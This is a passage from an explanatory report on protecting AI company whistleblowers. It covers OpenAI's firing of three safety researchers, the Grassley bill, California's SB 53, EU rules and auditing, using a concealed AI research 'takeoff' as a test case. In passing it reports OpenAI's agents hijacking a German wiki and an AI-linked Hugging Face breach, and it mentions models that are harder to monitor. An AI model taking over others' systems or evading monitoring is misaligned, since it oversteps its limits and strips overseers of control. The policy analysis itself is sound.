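At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR, which examined the Hugging Face breach as an outside evaluator (an independent organisation that a company lets study its AI systems or safety incidents). Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. Wang had also coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made popular.

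OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the three researchers had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Bloomberg reported that some of this information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). On 9 October, OpenAI repeated in a post on X that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required "a high degree of trust" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). OpenAI did not say what any of the researchers had shared.

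The researchers had published their own account the day before, in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave a separate explanation for each of them:

- Korbak had tried to follow the rules on dealing with outside investigators while the company was still writing them. He said on X that OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR" was his job.
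- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable by humans. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove the access, but it had not done so. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

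The three also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, for an article about new model architectures that are supposedly harder to monitor. They wrote that they did not know who had.

According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the safety group Redwood Research. Neither side had mentioned this in those earlier statements. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, but the setting also prevents an employer from checking what someone sent. OpenAI had itself brought in Redwood and METR to study the breach, so contact with Redwood was not suspicious in itself.

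The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. But Balesni says he shared edited material, so the dispute may partly be about what counts as confidential. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages or the policies. "Whistleblowers" may also be the wrong word for the three, since they defend themselves by saying they were doing their jobs. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI wrote that no law he knew of protected disclosures to private safety organisations.

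On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to keep the company's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply to Casar had left out the two employees' warnings. They requested answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

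The dismissals probably made other staff less willing to talk, whichever account is true. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and that if normal conduct could suddenly become grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They have an obvious interest in saying so, but OpenAI has not publicly explained what they did wrong. An employee who wanted to talk to METR about a sudden jump in research speed would have to guess whether that was allowed. OpenAI denied abandoning its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

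### How long disclosure took

All of these events became public within months, despite the company's silence about some of them, but insiders seldom revealed them.

| Event | When it happened | When it became public | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 10–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's role in the breach | Discovered 20 July | 21 July | OpenAI |
| Hijacking of the German wiki | May–June | 4 September | Outside researchers, through Reuters; staff added that they had known |
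| Employees' warnings to executives | Months before July | 29 September | The employees, through the New York Times |

Hugging Face could detect the break-in on its own servers, and researchers found the wiki edits on a website anyone could read. A takeoff confined to a company's own computers would have no victim to announce it and leave no such traces for researchers to find. The public would have to rely on people like the two employees who wrote to their executives, and those two took longer to reach the public than Hugging Face or the researchers did.

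The leak to The Information is better evidence that a takeoff would not stay hidden. Somebody apparently passed on technical information about how advanced models work, even though no outside victim had already brought the subject to public attention. An insider exposing a takeoff would have to do much the same. But Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree to limits on such models, so even insiders who share a leaker's fears may wish the leaker had kept quiet.

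## What whistleblower law and company policies would change

People who trust insiders to speak up and people who doubt it agree that fear of punishment keeps some insiders quiet. US law currently does little to reduce that fear. Government employees can report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public without breaking any rule, but private-sector workers are mostly protected only in particular industries or when reporting particular offences. Staff of publicly traded AI companies may be protected under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if their reports concern securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

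Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is the most important whistleblower law for most people at the leading AI companies. It protects workers who report a violation of any law to the government or inside the company. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that the section does not protect someone who reports a serious danger that breaks no law. The Right to Warn signatories complained about this gap.

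### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill to fill that gap on 15 May 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It would forbid their employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish them for two kinds of report:

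- An "AI security vulnerability" is any lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.
- An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The danger standard would let an employee report a danger even if nothing illegal has happened. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that federal employees have relied on the same phrase for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The bill would protect an employee even if she is mistaken, as long as she reasonably believes that what she reports meets the definition.

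She could take her report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, she could tell a supervisor or anyone she reasonably believes has the authority to deal with the problem.

If the company punished her, she would complain to the Labor Department. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury hear the case. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages that include her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first, so exit papers like OpenAI's could not remove them.

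Luskin points out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the bill offers whistleblowers no reward. By contrast, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012.

### Where the bills stand

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and 22 groups wrote to the chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. Industry had put up no substantial resistance, so Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, thought the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, but it was still in committee a year later.

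In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists about 90 amendments to the defence bill, all "ordered to lie on the table", meaning the Senate had them on file but had not taken them up. Neither the original whistleblower bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December.

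A third version, the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, is weaker. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it on 4 June 2026. Its whistleblower section copies most of Grassley's text but leaves out security vulnerabilities and defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law only. It also protects "any other lawful disclosure" covered by the statute for government employees, and that statute includes the danger standard. A court might read this as protecting AI company staff who report dangers, or might decide that it adds nothing for people outside government. Obernolte had co-sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill, which does not have this ambiguity.

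The draft would also stop states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). After the Hugging Face breach, another House member, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee session on it in September and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

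### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects AI company employees who report a specific and substantial danger, but only if it arises from a "catastrophic risk". That means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as an AI-assisted weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models might not qualify. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* favors the federal bill because it would protect more people for a wider range of disclosures.

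From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and shareholders as well as employees. If a whistleblower shows that she made a report and was then treated badly, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. But it only protects people who report breaches, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market.

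### An engineer with something to report

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco learns that an unreleased model now does most of her company's research. The company has told no outsiders and has broken no law.

Under Grassley's bill, reporting fast research would not be enough to protect her, because speed is not itself a danger. She would need to reasonably believe that the research posed a specific danger, for example because the model was training its successor and nobody was checking the results. Bullock and Arnold expect that fears of "highly speculative future harms" would probably not qualify, and her employer's lawyers would surely describe an intelligence explosion that way.

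She would also need to believe that the company had failed to respond appropriately. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete this condition, which they say no comparable federal law contains. They warn that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The condition is especially awkward for someone who goes to her manager first, as most people would. If nobody in charge knew of the danger until she raised it, the company had arguably not yet failed to respond.

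The rule on security vulnerabilities might offer her an easier route, because it has no danger test. A model that could do most of a leading company's research would count as state of the art. If she thought a thief could copy it, she could report the weak security to Congress, and she could hardly do so without explaining what the model was.

Her protection would depend on whom she told:

| She tells | Grassley's bill, if enacted | SB 53 | EU rules |
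|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes, if she reasonably sees an unaddressed danger or a security lapse | Only if her job covers safety incidents and the risk is catastrophic | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act |
| Congress | Yes, on the same terms | Unclear, since the law refers to "a federal authority" | No |
| An outside evaluator | No | No | Probably not |
| A newspaper | No | No | Only for a breach, and usually only after official channels fail |

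An outside evaluator such as METR might be the best judge of whether her claim was true, but none of these laws clearly lets her ask one. Korbak was in a similar position. OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR and later dismissed him. She could safely tell a member of Congress, but that member might have no one on staff able to assess her claim.

The assumption that the company had broken no law may not hold for long. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If the company ignored its own framework's limit on AI self-improvement, or misled the state about the risk, it would break California law. Section 1102.5 would then protect any California employee who reported the violation to the government, whatever her job. Luskin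 wants federal law to also protect people who report breaches of a company's own safety procedures. As written, Grassley's bill covers breaches of federal law but not state law.

### Would it have mattered in 2026?

Grassley's bill would probably have mattered most in the case of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents hijacked. Employees who knew about the hijacking could have told Casar's office with federal protection. They arguably wouldn't have needed to rely on the danger standard, because taking over someone else's website may break federal computer-crime law.

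The bill would have done less for the two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring, because it protects internal reports like theirs but does not require anyone to act on them. It would not have protected Kokotajlo's public criticism, though OpenAI could not have used a contract to stop him from going to Congress.

Stronger legal protection would make a hidden takeoff more likely to be exposed, but how much more likely depends on how many people know about it. In the earlier illustration, 50 people share the secret for six months and each has a 0.3% chance of talking in any year. If legal protection doubled that chance, the probability of exposure would rise from 7% to 14%, so the secret would still probably hold. With 1,000 people, the probability would rise from 78% to 95%.

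### Criticisms of the federal bill

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch support the bill but think it would come too late for many employees. It would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower who had already spoken, but the company could still present the agreement to everyone else. They cite a March 2026 Government Accountability Office report, which found that sweeping agreements deter people who don't know the agreements are unenforceable. SEC Rule 21F-17 addresses this problem by making it an offence to impede someone from reporting to the commission, even if the attempt fails. One company paid an $18 million penalty under the rule in fiscal year 2024. Gitau and colleagues propose similar wording for AI companies. OpenAI's exit papers are a good argument for their proposal, since they discouraged people from speaking for years even though the company says it never took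 back anyone's equity.

The bill also leaves out people who test AI systems without being paid by the developer, because it defines an employer as someone who "pays any compensation" to the whistleblower. Gitau and colleagues point out that evaluators often work under unpaid partnerships, so a researcher who found that a company had hidden a test result might have no protection against that company. A narrow definition also weakened Sarbanes-Oxley, which originally covered employees of public companies. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later amended it, but it would be easier to write the AI bill broadly from the start.

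The bill provides double back pay but does not specify whether pay includes shares, and a California court has held that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash, "double" back pay for a year would be roughly one year of ordinary pay, equity included. An employee could also win her case and keep her shares but still need the company's permission to sell them. Sayidali and colleagues think one sentence naming the loss of equity as retaliation would settle the matter.

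Many researchers also need their employer's sponsorship to stay in the United States. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to treat withdrawing a visa petition as retaliation and to let the employee stay and work while her complaint is pending. For someone with a family in the country, these protections might matter more than double pay.

Even under a well-drafted law, retaliation would be hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is true. Under the bill, someone in her position would only have to show that her report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear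 and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation if the punishment came within 90 days of the report, as California already does. That might protect a few people who deserved to be fired, but the company could still rebut the presumption with evidence.

Companies reasonably worry about losing secrets. Bullock and Arnold write that a law that protected too much could let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to competitors. The bill addresses this by protecting reports to officials and managers but not to the press. A smaller risk remains because employees can report to any member of Congress, and the bill sets no rules for how members must store what they receive. A method for automating AI research would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. But an engineer could report how much research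 had sped up without explaining how, and a congressional committee could demand the technical details under its own security arrangements.

She would have a harder time if she needed company documents to back up her claim, because the bill protects "any lawful act" and a company could argue that copying its files was unlawful.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect disclosures to the public as well, if official channels have failed, would be futile, or are too slow for an imminent danger. They acknowledge that this has no precedent in the United States. Their proposal resembles the fourth Right to Warn principle and would face the same objection that Achiam raised. But it is narrower, because it excludes classified information and usually requires a whistleblower to try official channels first. It is also more useful for a takeoff than for most other dangers, since an agency that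 took six months to consider a report could easily answer too late.

### Companies' own policies

A company could give its staff much of this protection without waiting for Congress. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns the same month. SB 53 now requires large developers in California to offer an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and brief their directors on the reports every quarter.

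Insiders disagree about how well internal reporting works. Askell found colleagues at Anthropic receptive, but the two OpenAI employees who wrote to executives did not find them receptive.

An internal channel is most useful when a company's leaders don't know about a problem. In a hidden takeoff they would know, and might have ordered the secrecy. SB 53's quarterly briefing could still help if executives were hiding the plan from the board. If the directors had approved the plan, they would learn from an anonymous report only that someone objected to it.

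### Reporting rules and auditors

Governments could instead require the companies to disclose a takeoff themselves. This would also help whistleblowers, because concealing one would become illegal, and it is much easier to report lawbreaking safely than to report a danger that breaks no law.

The Great American AI Act draft would require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the government would set up a confidential channel for their reports on that risk. But developers would not have to publish a transparency report on a model until they made it available to others, so a model used only internally would not need one. The draft also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but it defines these as stolen model weights, failed safeguards or loss of control, which would not include a takeoff that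 was going to plan.

The draft's audits would be harder to avoid. Every six months, a large developer would have to hire a government-licensed auditor independent of the AI industry. The auditor could demand unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff. If "emergent model capabilities" invalidated its last favourable finding, the auditor would have seven days to tell the government. This seven-day rule matters more than the regular schedule, because a company whose research ran at ten times its normal speed would make five years of ordinary progress between two audits. The public might still learn nothing, since the draft exempts audit reports from freedom-of-information requests.

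Some auditing is due to begin sooner. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due to be in place. An auditor chosen and paid by the company, with no legal right to see everything, could miss a project that the company chose not to disclose.

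Auditors would therefore still need employees to tell them where to look. Neither Grassley's bill nor the House draft includes private auditors among the people employees can safely report to. If an engineer told the auditor about a model her managers had left off the list, the company could punish her for it, and she might have no claim under either proposal.
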